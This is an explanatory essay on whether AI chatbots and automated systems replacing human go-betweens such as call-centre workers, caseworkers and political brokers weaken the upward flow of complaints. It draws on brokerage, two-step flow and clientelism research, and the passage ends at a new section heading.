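# Does replacing human intermediaries with AI cut off the feedback that oversight depends on?

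## What is a feedback channel, and what do go-betweens do in it?

A call-centre worker who hears about the same fault ten times in a morning will often tell a manager. Suppose she works for an energy company, and ten callers complain that it has charged them twice since they changed banks. Her job is to calm each caller and arrange a refund. Her job description probably doesn't mention looking for a common cause, but the company may learn of the fault from her before any engineer or auditor finds it.

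Many people hold jobs like hers. Party workers explain a candidate's policies on doorsteps, and caseworkers explain a welfare office's decisions to claimants. Each is an intermediary, or go-between, which is a person or system that carries messages or services between people or organisations that do not deal with each other directly. Their most visible work is downward, from the organisation to the public. They also carry preferences, complaints and warnings from the people affected by decisions to those who make them, and this upward flow is less visible. Parties, companies and public agencies now hand some of the downward work to chatbots, voice agents and automated decision systems, and it is unclear what happens to the upward flow when they do. If oversight means people's ability to notice what a system does wrong and get it changed, it depends on the answer.

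A broker is an intermediary who links parties that have no direct tie, and who can therefore shape or withhold what passes between them. A related idea is the "two-step flow", the finding from 1940s election studies that media messages reach many people through better-informed acquaintances. A street-level bureaucrat is a public employee, such as a caseworker, who deals with citizens directly and has discretion over their cases. When the go-between is an AI system, there are usually two organisations involved, the developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which is the company or agency that offers it to the public. A complaint typed into a chatbot may reach the deployer's records and go no further.

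### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim under test is that replacing human intermediaries with AI destroys the upward flow of feedback. The weak form is that replacement removes a flow that nobody designed, and that the flow stays lost unless someone builds a substitute.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) comes close to the strong form. It describes a cycle in automated welfare decisions in which officials fall back on defending their procedures and citizens give up or resist in scattered ways, until the two sides no longer have a way to argue about who should get support. On this account, pressure from civic groups outside the system can then correct it in ways that no internal feedback mechanism can. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, summarises a broader argument by Woody Hartzog and Jessica Silbey that AI diminishes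 transparency, cooperation and accountability in the rule of law, higher education, the free press and civic life. They warn that institutions will dissolve if no rules limit AI's spread, which leaves room for repair and so places their argument nearer the weak form than the title suggests.

A single automated service that carries complaints upward as well as its staff once did would refute the strong form. The weak form would survive that case, as long as someone had deliberately designed the service to do this. It would be in doubt if human go-betweens turned out to carry very little upward, or if automated systems carried complaints to decision-makers without anyone having planned it.

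### From fault to correction in six steps

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Feedback*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies), defines feedback as information about the results of a process that serves to change the process. Negative feedback reduces the distance from a goal, as a steam engine's governor does when it holds the speed steady. By this definition, a complaint that sits unread in a database is not feedback, because it changes nothing. A feedback channel is therefore the whole chain by which people notice a problem, voice it, record it, recognise it as a pattern, pass it up and act on it.

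The double charge shows what a human go-between does. Somebody has to notice the error, and many customers do not read their bank statements. A worker who has the account open for another reason can see the second payment and mention it. The customer then has to report the problem, and the first description is often vague ("my bill's gone mad"). By asking when it started and what changed, the worker turns the complaint into a statement that someone could check.

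The next step is recording, where much of the information can be lost. If the worker picks "billing query" from a menu and closes the call, the company has a record of the contact but not of the fault. Somebody usually recognises the pattern from memory, on the fourth or tenth call, or over lunch with a colleague who has had similar calls that morning. Of the six steps, recognising the pattern is the one an organisation is least likely to have written down as anyone's task.

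The worker then has to decide whether the problem is worth a manager's time and whether raising it will make trouble for her, so reporting it sometimes takes courage. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* notes that officials often have incentives to defend an existing system rather than expose its weaknesses, even as evidence of harm mounts. Finally, someone with authority has to get the payment software changed and, ideally, tell the call centre so that staff can inform the next caller.

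The same worker thus passes on messages and filters them. She loses some complaints because she is rushed or afraid, and improves others by asking the right question. Any comparison with an AI system has to count both the losses and the improvements.

### Leaving, complaining and raising the alarm

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two choices for people who find that a firm, a party or a state is getting worse. They can leave it (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice). An organisation can tell from exit that something is wrong, but it learns what the problem is from voice. An energy company that loses 400 customers in a month knows only that they left, whereas one angry caller can tell it that it charged them twice.

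Hirschman thought that the easier it is to leave, the less people complain. His example was a publicly funded school in decline. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people best able to say where it is failing. Loyalty slows this loss by keeping some dissatisfied people from leaving, so they continue to complain. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, built a formal model in which customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, where they have few alternatives, and tested it on tweets to major US airlines. But departures can also lead the people who remain to speak up, as in East Germany in 1989, when the wave of people leaving drove those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

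Later writers on employment added a further response, in which people stay, put up with the problem and tell nobody. This response matters a great deal for automated services. A benefit claimant cannot switch to another welfare office. If complaining becomes harder, she will probably stay silent, and to those overseeing the service her silence will look much like satisfaction. Some common measures also fail to distinguish the two, including the containment rate, which is the share of customer contacts that an automated system ends without passing them to a human.

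McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress can oversee an agency. As McCubbins later restated it in *Abdication or Delegation?*, legislators can use "police patrols", actively looking for misbehaviour, or "fire alarms", waiting until concerned groups complain. He expected politicians to prefer alarms because they spend less time searching, can assume that whatever reaches them matters to voters, and earn credit for putting it right. They also don't need to master the technical detail of an agency's work, so long as they gather enough information to infer whether the agency is serving their interests.

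Alarms depend on procedures, and McCubbins found many of these in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It requires agencies to give notice before they make policy, take comments from interested parties, and connect their decisions to the evidence before them. These rules let affected groups find out what an agency is doing and call on Congress while there is still time to intervene. However, elaborate procedures favour well-financed groups, and McCubbins observed that members of Congress lose little when diffuse groups stay out of the process, since such groups seldom become an electoral force.

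Scholars have long disagreed about how well this works. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) described two camps. One assumes that bureaucrats use their expertise to mislead legislators, and so concludes that delegating power means giving it up. The other is reassured by the extensive use of oversight. McCubbins considered fire alarms the most common kind of congressional oversight, but Congress also does a lot of oversight that no particular alarm prompted.

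In the call centre, the worker who walks over to her manager's desk is raising an alarm. The manager gets this warning at almost no extra cost, because the company already pays her to answer the phone. Searching a chatbot's conversation logs for faults nobody has yet described is patrol work, and someone has to want it done, pay for it and decide what to look for. If AI replaces the worker, the company may save her wages but have to pay for patrols it has not budgeted for.

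### Institutions as loops

All of this fits a wider model that several political scientists began to develop in the 1960s, which describes government as a system that takes in information and responds to it. Seibel (2012), in *Berechnendes Regieren*, regards Karl Deutsch's *The Nerves of Government* (1963) as a change of paradigm, because Thomas Hobbes had based his philosophy of the state on geometry and mechanics, while Deutsch turned to cybernetics. Easton (1965), in *A systems analysis of political life*, gave separate chapters to the conversion of wants into demands, the communication channels that regulate the flow of demands, and the processes that reduce that flow. A want becomes a demand only when someone puts it to the system. The call-centre worker who questions a confused customer does a small version of that conversion.

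*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, applies this tradition to AI. It divides governance into three linked stages. In the input stage, citizens send demands, preferences and information to institutions through voting, protest, public comment, litigation and routine contact with officials. In the processing stage, institutions combine and rank what they have received and make decisions. In the feedback stage, they report their decisions back in a form that people can understand and contest. The paper uses "feedback" for what institutions send down to the public, so most of what a feedback channel carries upward counts as input in its terms.

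Their main point is about the links between the stages. Input has to affect processing, and what comes back has to be clear enough for people to object to it. Even a well-behaved model can weaken these links by flooding the input, making the processing opaque, or producing decisions that are hard to audit. They give the example of a public consultation that checks every participant's identity. Even there, once most people use AI to write their comments, officials can no longer treat a well-argued letter as a sign of effort or strong feeling. McCubbins had considered the expense of taking part useful because it showed how serious a group was. When complaints take little effort, the institution receives more of them and learns less from each about the person who sent it.

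Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that agencies will use AI to sort the flood. They call any such triage system a high-stakes filter, whose errors and incentives shape who gets heard. The human go-between was also a filter. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that participation has long favoured organised and well-resourced groups, and claim that AI can intensify that inequality. This claim is again closer to the weak form than to the strong.

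Some critics reject the very idea of a feedback loop. Eubanks (2025), in *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a review of Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's book *Rewiring Democracy*, objects to the book's premise that democracy is an information system for turning individual preferences into group decisions. She argues that people form preferences in the course of governing, and that street-level officials create and modify policy as often as they execute it. *AI and Democratic Publics* examines how AI might reshape lasting publics and the feedback loops they depend on, whereas most scholarship focuses on deliberation and on choosing citizens by lot. If Eubanks is right, a caseworker does more than relay a claimant's complaint. The two may work out together what the complaint is, and the caseworker may bend a rule so that the complaint never needs to be passed on. Counting the messages passed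 upward would miss both. This limits the six-step model, although it remains useful for the narrower question of whether a known kind of fault reaches someone who can fix it.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the steps combine. Suppose the double charge affects 1,000 customers. The company could have a staffed call centre, a chatbot whose logs hardly anyone examines, or the same chatbot with logs that the company searches well. "Flagged" means that the pattern is both recognised and passed up.

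| | Staff | Chatbot, logs barely examined | Chatbot, logs searched well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers hit by the fault | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Complain | 200 (20%) | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| Recorded as a fault | 100 (50%) | 300 (100%) | 300 (100%) |
| Flagged to someone who can act | 30 (30%) | 6 (2%) | 150 (50%) |

The number of reports that arrive is the number of people affected multiplied by the rate at each step. With the chatbot, 50% more people complain, perhaps because it answers at midnight, and it logs every word. Together those gains triple the number of recorded complaints. But the flagging rate falls fifteenfold, from 30% to 2%, so the manager gets a fifth of the reports she used to get. With a good search, she gets five times as many as she did with the staff. The break-even point is a flagging rate of 10%, at which 300 logged complaints yield the same 30 reports as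 the staff did. Whether the manager gets more or fewer reports therefore depends on the flagging step, which nobody had designed in the call centre.

Staff and log searches can flag the same share of complaints on average but miss different kinds. Staff notice things more or less independently, so if one worker misses a pattern, another may catch it. A log search tends to treat every complaint of a given kind the same way. It may find nearly all 300 double charges if it has a category for them, and none if it doesn't. A 50% flagging rate could therefore mean that the manager hears about every case of half the faults and no cases of the rest, with new and unexpected faults the most likely to be missed.

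The rates also affect one another. If complaining becomes so easy that the 300 messages about the double charge arrive among 30,000 about everything else, the share that anyone flags may well drop. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this kind of congestion. And 150 reports won't get the double charge fixed if the manager who receives them has no authority over the payment software.

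## What does research on brokers and opinion leaders say about messages going up?

When the call-centre worker warns her manager about the double charge, she is doing what sociologists call brokerage. *Network Brokerage* (Kwon, Rondi and colleagues, 2020) reviews 170 studies of brokerage from journals in management and related fields. It credits the idea to the sociologists Georg Simmel and Mark Granovetter, though neither used the word. Simmel wrote about how a third party changes the relationship between two others. Granovetter argued in 1973 that close friends of the same person usually get to know each other, so the ties that connect separate circles tend to be weak.

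In 1992, Ronald Burt shifted attention from the weakness of ties between groups to the gap they cross, which he called a structural hole. A person with contacts on both sides hears things that neither side would hear alone, and decides what to pass across. A good caseworker is therefore valuable to a ministry, but the ministry has no easy way to check what she leaves out.

### Brokers who separate and brokers who join

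Simmel had already noticed that the person in the middle can benefit from that position. He called such a person the *tertius gaudens*, which Thomas Faist's 2014 working paper *Brokerage in Cross-Border Migration* translates as "the third party who enjoys". Burt prefers *tertius separans*, the third who separates, because brokers can also profit from bringing people together.

A separating broker may pass things between the two sides herself, or she may settle matters so that the two sides never need to meet. Roberto Fernandez and Roger Gould's example of the second kind was the Federal Reserve Bank in a large US city, which served as a clearing house for the smaller banks around it. A caseworker does something similar when she quietly corrects a client's payment and the ministry never learns that its software made a mistake.

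David Obstfeld (2005) described the *tertius iungens*, or "third who joins", a broker who introduces two sides or helps them work together. For example, a caseworker might get a client an appointment with the official who wrote a rule, so that the client can complain about it in her own words. Some of these brokers are no longer needed after the introduction, while others have to stay to keep the relationship going. The same person may keep two sides apart in one task and join them in another. Kwon and colleagues report Wayne Baker and Obstfeld's argument that keeping people apart works better in competitive markets, while joining them works better where people cooperate.

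Researchers have studied brokers' positions in networks far more than what brokers do in them. A person can have contacts in two groups for years without passing anything between them, and outsiders may not notice, because people tend to imagine contacts where none exist. A minister who knows that caseworkers meet clients every day may well assume that complaints are reaching the ministry.

Katherine Stovel and Lynette Shaw reviewed the sociological work on brokerage in 2012. They wrote that it can ease trade, conversation and politics between groups that would otherwise have no contact, but that it also often leads to exploitation and corruption and can deepen existing inequalities.

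### Five roles, and the direction of the arrows

*Structures of Mediation* (Gould and Fernandez, 1989) gave researchers a way to count brokerage. Person b brokers between a and c when a has a tie to b and b has a tie to c, but a has no tie to c. It doesn't matter whether c has a tie to a. For example, if a ministry writes to every client directly but clients can reach the ministry only through a caseworker, the caseworker is a broker only for messages going up.

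Gould and Fernandez then divided the population into groups that don't overlap. Three people can be distributed among groups in exactly five ways, and each way is a role. The table uses invented examples and the notation from R Documentation's *Perform a Gould-Fernandez Brokerage Analysis*, the manual page for software that counts the roles.

| Role | Path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | A → A → A | A caseworker passes one colleague's warning to another colleague |
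| Itinerant broker | A → B → A | A caseworker tells one client what another client found out |
| Gatekeeper | A → B → B | A caseworker, as a ministry employee, tells the ministry what a client reported |
| Representative | A → A → B | A client takes other clients' complaints to the ministry |
| Liaison | A → B → C | An independent advice charity takes a client's complaint to the ministry |

A broker's score in each role is the number of ordered pairs she connects in that way, so a path from a client to the ministry and a path from the ministry to that client count separately. For example, a caseworker might exchange messages with four clients and a ministry, none of which have direct contact with one another. She connects each client to the ministry and the ministry to each client, which makes 8 ordered pairs. She also connects each client to the three others, which adds 4 × 3 = 12 and brings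 her total to 20.

The name of her upward role depends on which group an analyst puts her in. If she is grouped with the clients, perhaps because she comes from their neighbourhood and they see her as one of them, she is their representative to the ministry, with a score of 4. If she is grouped with the ministry, which pays her, she is a gatekeeper on the same four upward paths and a representative only for messages going down. If she forms a group of her own, she is a liaison in both directions. The same number of clients can get messages to the ministry through her in all three cases.

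The ministry might replace her with a system that only sends out decisions, or with a chatbot that takes questions from clients but forwards nothing. Or it could combine the first system with a separate complaints line direct to the ministry.

| Number of ordered pairs | Caseworker | One-way relay | Chatbot that forwards nothing | One-way relay plus complaints line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry → go-between → client | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
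| Client → go-between → ministry | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Client → go-between → client | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Client → ministry, directly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

All three replacements keep the downward role. If the caseworker is counted as one of the clients' group, each replacement also reduces the upward "representative" score to zero. A diagram without arrows would not show this loss, because the caseworker, the one-way relay and the chatbot would each appear as the same star with the go-between in the middle. An official who asks only whether clients still receive their decisions would miss it too.

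But the upward row can show a zero even when clients' messages reach the ministry. With the complaints line, clients no longer need a broker to contact the ministry, so by Gould and Fernandez's definition there is no upward brokerage to count. Their messages may still be less informative than those sent through a broker, because nobody has helped them work out what went wrong.

The chatbot's score of 12 shows a weakness in the method, which counts routes along which something could travel. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh carries nothing from one client to the next. LibreTexts' *Brokerage*, a textbook chapter by Robert Hanneman and Mark Riddle, warns against reading such scores as evidence of what anyone actually does. Dividing any connected population into groups will produce brokers, even if the groups are random. In the chapter's example, a network of ten organisations,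 the two highest-scoring brokers had profiles close to what chance would produce.

*Brokering the Research Practice Gap* (2015) reports on interviews with 19 administrators and staff in two US school districts about how they looked for information on teaching, health and social skills programmes. All five roles appeared in their accounts, but only gatekeepers, representatives and liaisons helped to move information between researchers and schools. This is partly due to the definitions, since coordinators and itinerant brokers connect members of the same group. The interviews were also about how schools look for research, so they provide little evidence on whether teachers' problems reached the researchers.

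The group a broker belongs to may affect what she passes on. According to a publication from the William T. Grant Foundation, a US research funder, gatekeepers may find filtering easiest because they share a setting with the recipient and can judge what the recipient will find worthwhile. A caseworker trained by the ministry knows which complaints it can act on and can put them in its language. For the same reason, she may drop a complaint that fits none of the ministry's categories, even though it could be the one the ministry most needs to hear.

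David Krackhardt (1999) described brokers who belong to two close-knit groups and are the only link between them. These brokers don't have the freedom of Gould and Fernandez's, because both groups watch them and expect loyalty. A caseworker who lives among her clients may understand their complaints better than anyone else in the office and still find it hard to report that some of them, or some of her colleagues, are cheating.

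### What Erie County and Decatur measured

Research on opinion leaders began with a different question, which was how voters make up their minds. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied this in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential election. They divided 2,400 people into four groups of 600. Interviewers went back to one group every month from May to November, so that the researchers could follow individuals as they changed their minds. They went back to each of the other groups once, for comparison.

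The study reported in *The People's Choice* (1944) found that voters were swayed more by the people around them than by newspapers or radio. Katz (2022) recalled in *His Master's Voice* that the researchers came to suspect that these influential people followed political news more closely than those they influenced. This was the origin of the two-step flow, and the influential people became known as opinion leaders. The book introduced the idea only near the end. Many women worked on this study and the next, and *The Women Who Proposed Two-Step Flow* (Herrero, 2025) describes their part in the work, drawing on archives.

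The Erie County study produced the hypothesis but was not designed to test it. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld tried to test it in Decatur, Illinois, and published the study as *Personal Influence* in 1955. Interviewers questioned more than 700 women in June 1945, and again in August, about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They asked each woman whether she had recently changed her mind or her habits, and who had influenced her. Then they tried to interview the person she named. Opinion leaders turned out to be specialists, so a woman whose friends copied her clothes was not necessarily the one they consulted about politics.

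*The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (Katz, 1957) reviewed several studies that each tried a different way of including personal relationships in survey research. Katz concluded that the studies had largely corroborated the two-step flow hypothesis and considerably refined it. One refinement was that opinion leaders used the media more than non-leaders did, but most of them were still influenced mainly by other people. Katz also wrote that opinion leadership depends on the values a person represents, what they know, and whom they know.

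All of this research measured downward influence. The interviewers asked who had changed a woman's mind, but they did not trace whether her new opinion ever reached a newspaper, a party or a member of Congress. An opinion leader is well placed to hear her neighbours' views, because conversation, unlike a radio broadcast, runs both ways. But she could know exactly what they thought about food prices and have no better way of reaching Washington than they did.

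Some later work looked for an upward flow. *Who sets the agenda?* (1996), by Hans-Bernd Brosius and Gabriel Weimann, examined agenda-setting, the process by which some topics come to seem more important than others. It compared news on the main German television networks from 1990 to 1993 with 28 surveys, each of more than 1,000 people. The study tested four versions of the two-step flow and focused on "early recognizers", people who pick up emerging issues before others. These people spread issues from the media to the public, as the original theory predicted. They also affected what the media covered, so issues moved from the public to the media as well.

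This is better evidence for an upward flow than anything from Erie County or Decatur, but it measured only topics. A television network can learn that viewers are worried about housing without learning what they want done about it, or which housing office has been losing their forms. Even after the evening news covers a topic, someone in government still has to act on it.

### The critics

Gitlin (1978), in *Media Sociology*, argued that the evidence was poor even for the downward flow. In *Personal Influence*, 58% of the changes of opinion on public affairs between June and August had involved no personal contact that the women interviewed could remember. In follow-up interviews with the people whom the women named as having influenced them, 71% confirmed it for shopping and 61% for fashion, but only 37% for public affairs. Gitlin concluded that the theory had failed in the only one of its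 four areas that mattered for democracy, and that *Personal Influence* had obscured this by treating a choice of soap flakes and a view on foreign policy as the same kind of event.

Katz and Lazarsfeld had anticipated some of this. They reported the awkward figures, called their work exploratory, and warned in footnotes that they had studied only short-run effects. They wrote that the media's slower influence on society might be much greater. Gitlin replied that the theory had spread without these warnings, which stayed in the footnotes. He also observed that the fieldwork was done before television became widespread. By his count, most of the later studies had contradicted or severely qualified the two-step flow, a much harsher verdict than Katz's in 1957.

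The 58% figure is not conclusive, because people forget conversations and Gitlin himself doubted that they can reliably say what changed their minds. In the other 42% of changes, the woman did remember a personal contact, which is a good deal of influence even if it is less than the theory predicted.

Another of his objections matters more for messages going up. To find experts on public affairs, the interviewers had asked the women whether they knew someone who kept up with the news and whom they could trust to explain it. This test identified people who followed the media closely, and Gitlin thought it odd to call them leaders. If he was right, a party that consults the best-informed person on each street may hear its own message repeated back, and would be least likely to hear the complaints of people who don't follow politics.

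Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds (2007) doubted that influential individuals matter as much as the theory supposes. They simulated the spread of opinions through networks and found that, under most of the conditions they tried, large cascades depended more on a critical mass of easily influenced people than on a few highly influential ones. Such results depend on how the modeller assumes people influence each other, and influential people did make a large difference under some conditions. The finding suggests that complaints could spread widely without any well-connected person taking them up. However, a complaint that has spread through a whole town may still need someone with a tie to the ministry to bring it to officials there.

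Lance Bennett and Jarol Manheim (2006) argued that the second step was disappearing. In their "one-step flow", organisations use data about individuals to send each person a tailored message, with no opinion leader to reinterpret it. In *The Two-Step Flow Theory in the Digital Age (2005–2025)* (2025), a review of about 60 studies, Safran Almakaty accepts that people now get much of their information directly, but finds that other people still shape how media messages affect them. Martin Hilbert and colleagues (2017) found both patterns on Twitter. Ordinary users mostly mentioned opinion leaders, but traditional media outlets received 80 to 90% of their mentions directly from ordinary users.

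The one-step flow also changes what an organisation learns. To tailor its messages, it has to collect information about the people who receive them, which is a kind of upward flow. But a campaign that tracks which of two messages gets more clicks learns only which one people preferred. A voter who dislikes both could have told a canvasser on her doorstep, but she has no way to tell the campaign through clicks.

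### Influencers and chatbots as opinion leaders

Social media have given some opinion leaders a much larger audience and a way to hear from it. Harff, Stehr and Schmuck (2025), in *Revisiting opinion leadership in the digital realm*, sort opinion leaders by their status and by how personally they communicate. The range runs from friends and local activists, who know their followers, to film stars and television presenters, who seldom reply to anyone. Influencers fall in between. They have mass audiences, but they built those audiences themselves, talk about their private lives, and answer at least some comments.

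In Harff and colleagues' model, influence runs in both directions. Followers suggest topics, help to make content and criticise influencers who misbehave. Influencers can speak for their communities and respond in public to journalists and parties, who may then have to adjust what they say. This comes closer to a theory of upward flow than anything in *Personal Influence*. But the model draws mainly on qualitative research, and Harff and colleagues call for larger quantitative comparisons between the types of opinion leader. They do not measure how often a follower's complaint reaches a politician through an influencer.

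Many complaints would also probably get lost on the way. An influencer with a million followers can't talk with each of them, so she answers them collectively, through polls and group chats. This works for a grievance that half of them share, but much less well for one that affects 40 people. Political campaigns also recruit influencers to spread their messages, and an influencer who works for a party has a reason to soften criticism of it.

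The typology can include opinion leaders who are not human. Harff and colleagues mention virtual influencers such as Lil Miquela, a computer-generated character with a social media following. A chatbot that people consult about politics or benefits is a less obvious case, and Katz's three criteria help to classify it. It can provide a great deal of information and reaches more people than any neighbour could, but it is harder to say whose values it represents, since it belongs to no group of friends or colleagues.

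The number of people an AI talks to is also misleading, because a complaint that comes up in 10,000 separate conversations is noticed as a pattern only if someone compares them. Almakaty's review describes a related problem with social media algorithms, which favour posts that get a reaction over posts from people with expertise. An agency that looked for complaints in what such an algorithm promotes would mostly find the entertaining or infuriating ones.

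### Why a broker may keep the message to herself

None of these theories implies that a broker will pass on complaints faithfully. Burt's broker benefits from the gap between the groups she connects, and some messages would close it. Suppose a fixer in a poor district charges clients $20 each to sort out missing benefit payments, and a software error sends her 50 clients a month, earning her $1,000. She is the person most likely to notice that all 50 cases have the same cause, but she would lose that income by telling the ministry. So she may report each case without mentioning the common cause, and the ministry would receive many complaints without learning about the error.

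A salaried caseworker earns nothing from the error, so she has less reason to hide it. But she may gain in other ways from being the only person who knows how to get round it, and reporting it may bring her extra work. Political brokers can help people in exchange for a promise to support their candidate instead of for money.

Competition weakens the fixer's position, because if a second fixer works in the same district, either of them might report the error. The ministry could also give clients a direct line, as in the network example, or hire the fixer and pay her for every fault she reports. Each remedy takes money or effort, and a ministry that doesn't know about the error may see no reason to adopt one.

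Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom (2011) observe in *Stabilizing brokerage* that brokerage is also fragile. The fixer's clients, for example, may suspect that she is too friendly with officials, while the officials may suspect that she exaggerates. Either side may try to bypass her. If she protects herself by favouring the ministry, her clients will stop telling her things, and less information will reach the ministry even though her position in the network hasn't changed.

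Messages often have to pass through several brokers. If a caseworker, her supervisor and a regional manager each pass on half of the complaints they hear, one in eight reaches the ministry. Kwon and colleagues found that having contacts who are brokers generally brings no extra benefit. It helps mainly when those contacts have something new to offer and are willing to share it. A regional manager whose bonus depends on having few complaints is unlikely to want to pass them on.

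Replacing the fixer with a free chatbot would remove the $20 charge and her reason for keeping quiet, but someone at the ministry would still have to search the records for the pattern.

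## How well do human brokers tell politicians what voters want?

Research from before the spread of AI gives an uneven baseline for judging it. The fullest evidence that brokers carry people's demands to officials comes from poor neighbourhoods in India, where many people have no other way to reach an official. The best measurements of distortion come from the United States, where researchers have compared what politicians and their aides believe about voters with what voters tell pollsters.

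### What slum residents look for in a broker

Pavan is an informal leader in one of the largest slums in Jaipur, in north India. The sign on his door gives his title as president and shows the lotus symbol of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). He helps his neighbours get identity documents, petitions the city for services, and keeps copies of the correspondence. The party expects him to turn his following into votes.

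Political scientists call this exchange of help for political support clientelism. Most had focused on the gifts that parties hand out through such leaders at election time. In *How Clients Select Brokers*, Auerbach and Thachil (2018) studied what residents want from a leader the rest of the year. In the summer of 2015, their team interviewed 2,199 people in 110 slums in Jaipur and Bhopal. Each person heard about two invented candidates for president of the slum's development committee and chose one. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' caste, religion, home state, party, job and schooling so they could measure the effect of each one separately.

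Education mattered most, with a college degree raising a candidate's chances of being chosen by 13.3 percentage points compared with no education. Belonging to the resident's own subcaste added 6.4 points and supporting the same party added 7.6, while ties to the party in power made no clear difference. A college graduate from another caste with a job in the municipal offices was about as likely to be chosen as an uneducated candidate from the resident's own caste who worked inside the slum (54.5% against 52.9%). When residents chose between two possible neighbours, a degree added only 7.9 points, so a general liking for educated people does not fully explain their preference for educated candidates.

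The reason they gave was that officials expect written applications, which many residents can't write. In Saraswati, a Jaipur slum of about 2,600 people that officials were threatening to clear, residents organised their own election in January 2008. Jagdish, a schoolteacher in his late twenties, beat an established leader by 458 votes to 317. In one very specific petition, he reminded officials that they had promised a sewer line before the last elections and had done nothing since.

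The experiment shows what residents want from a broker but doesn't measure how often a petition gets a sewer built. Anirudh Krishna's *Active Social Capital* (2002), a study of 69 north Indian villages, comes closer to measuring results. Krishna found a new kind of leader, often young, with some schooling and from a lower caste, whom villagers approached when they needed something from the state. Trust among villagers contributed much more to a village's development where a capable leader of this kind could deal with officials.

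Jennifer Bussell's *Clients and Constituents* (2019) studies politicians above the local level. Bussell surveyed Indian citizens and politicians, shadowed legislators and ran a field experiment on how they respond to requests. She found that people often appeal to a state or national politician because someone lower down has failed them, and that these politicians frequently help without regard to how the person votes. A request that a local broker drops may therefore still reach a politician by another route, if the person has the time and confidence to try again.

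### Whose requests a broker takes up

In a 2012 survey of 1,925 residents in 80 of the same slums, only 12% thought officials would pay attention to them if they went alone. *Cultivating Clients* (Auerbach and Thachil, 2020) reports this figure and a second experiment, this time with the brokers. No list of slum leaders existed, so the researchers built one from residents' answers and party records, then interviewed 629 of the 914 people on it. Of these leaders, 86% said they wrote and submitted petitions for public services, and 94% said they helped residents get voter identity cards and ration cards, which entitle a household to subsidised food.

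The leaders were then shown pairs of invented residents who wanted the same thing, such as a streetlight for their alley, and said which one a leader should help first. Sharing the leader's party raised a resident's chances by 13.7 percentage points, and having lived in the slum for ten years rather than a few months raised them by 12.7. Residents with insecure, low-status jobs had a 10-point advantage over those with municipal jobs. Caste and religion made almost no difference, although many theories of Indian politics expect brokers to favour their own group. The leaders' actual clients also crossed caste lines, as 77% of leaders named at least one person from another subcaste among the last five who had come to them.

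Auerbach and Thachil attribute these choices to the leaders' ambition. Two-thirds of the leaders already held a position in a party, and most said that popularity in the slum was the main reason parties gave out such positions. A leader with a reputation for helping only his own caste would have a small following in a mixed slum. Established residents have more friends to tell about a leader's good work.

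This is good news for most residents, but not for newcomers. Of the people who had arrived within the past five years, 63% still needed a ration card, compared with 10% of those who had lived there for ten years or more. So the people with the most basic need were among those leaders least wanted to help. Women may also do worse. Nearly 88% of the leaders were men. In the residents' survey, people in low-status jobs were more likely than others to have met a leader for help if their jobs were done mainly by men, and less likely if they were done mainly by women.

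Competition among leaders limits the damage. Residents named nearly 1,000 leaders, or about nine per slum, so a resident turned away by one can usually try another, although the leaders in a slum may all prefer the same kinds of client.

### Brokers who serve themselves or the party

*Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (2013), by Susan Stokes, Thad Dunning, Marcelo Nazareno and Valeria Brusco, gives a much less flattering account. A party employs brokers because they know things it can't easily find out, such as whose child is ill or who stayed at home on election day. For the same reason, it struggles to check their work. Party leaders prefer to spend money on undecided voters, whose minds a favour might change, while brokers prefer to spend it on loyal supporters, who are cheaper to keep and make a broker's following look large. Brokers may also pocket some of the money. The researchers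 surveyed about 800 brokers in four Argentine provinces and found that they did favour loyal voters.

Their theory is about resources passed down to voters, but it also has implications for information passed up to the party. A broker who spends the party's money on people who would have voted for it anyway has a reason to describe them as undecided. If the broker does so, the party gets a false picture of its support. The book also argues that party leaders in Britain and the United States turned against their brokers as electorates grew and other ways of reaching voters became cheaper, which happened long before parties could replace brokers with AI.

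The Argentine and Indian findings are less contradictory than they look. Leaders in both countries favoured supporters of their own party. But slum leaders in Jaipur and Bhopal had to win over neighbours who could easily turn to another leader, and most of these slum leaders thought a party would judge them by how well they did this. A broker whose position depends mainly on party headquarters has less reason to listen to neighbours.

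Something like this seems to have happened in Artvin, a province on Turkey's Black Sea coast. The ruling Justice and Development Party won seven of its eight districts in the 2014 local elections. In 2017 the party replaced some of its district presidents, who act as the main brokers between residents and the state. Altun (2025) argues in *When Clientelism is in Crisis* that by then a candidate's standing in the party counted for more than local standing. In 2019 the party lost five of the seven districts and promptly dismissed the presidents there.

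Altun spent six months in Artvin in 2024 and spoke to 40 voters, 16 party members and 8 district presidents. One participant said that one president would write your problem on a cigarette paper and then probably throw it away, while another would immediately phone the head of the relevant office and put the call on speaker. Even if the call achieved nothing, the person with the problem had proof that it had been passed on, which few complaints procedures provide.

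A different president got on well with local people but misjudged which voters the party could win. He courted opposition supporters, who were never going to switch, while the party's own voters concluded that nobody would offer them anything. Party members told Altun that they had warned the president, but that headquarters had listened to him, the person it had put in charge, and not to them.

It is hard to say how much the brokers contributed to the defeat. The interviews took place five years after the election, and people tend to remember someone's faults after seeing him lose. The party also lost Istanbul and Ankara in 2019, after a currency crisis, so the causes can't all have been local. The presidents denied having any real influence on the result. Altun suspected that they were censoring themselves and left their accounts out of the main analysis, which therefore rests on what their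 critics and constituents said.

### American politicians and the people who contact them

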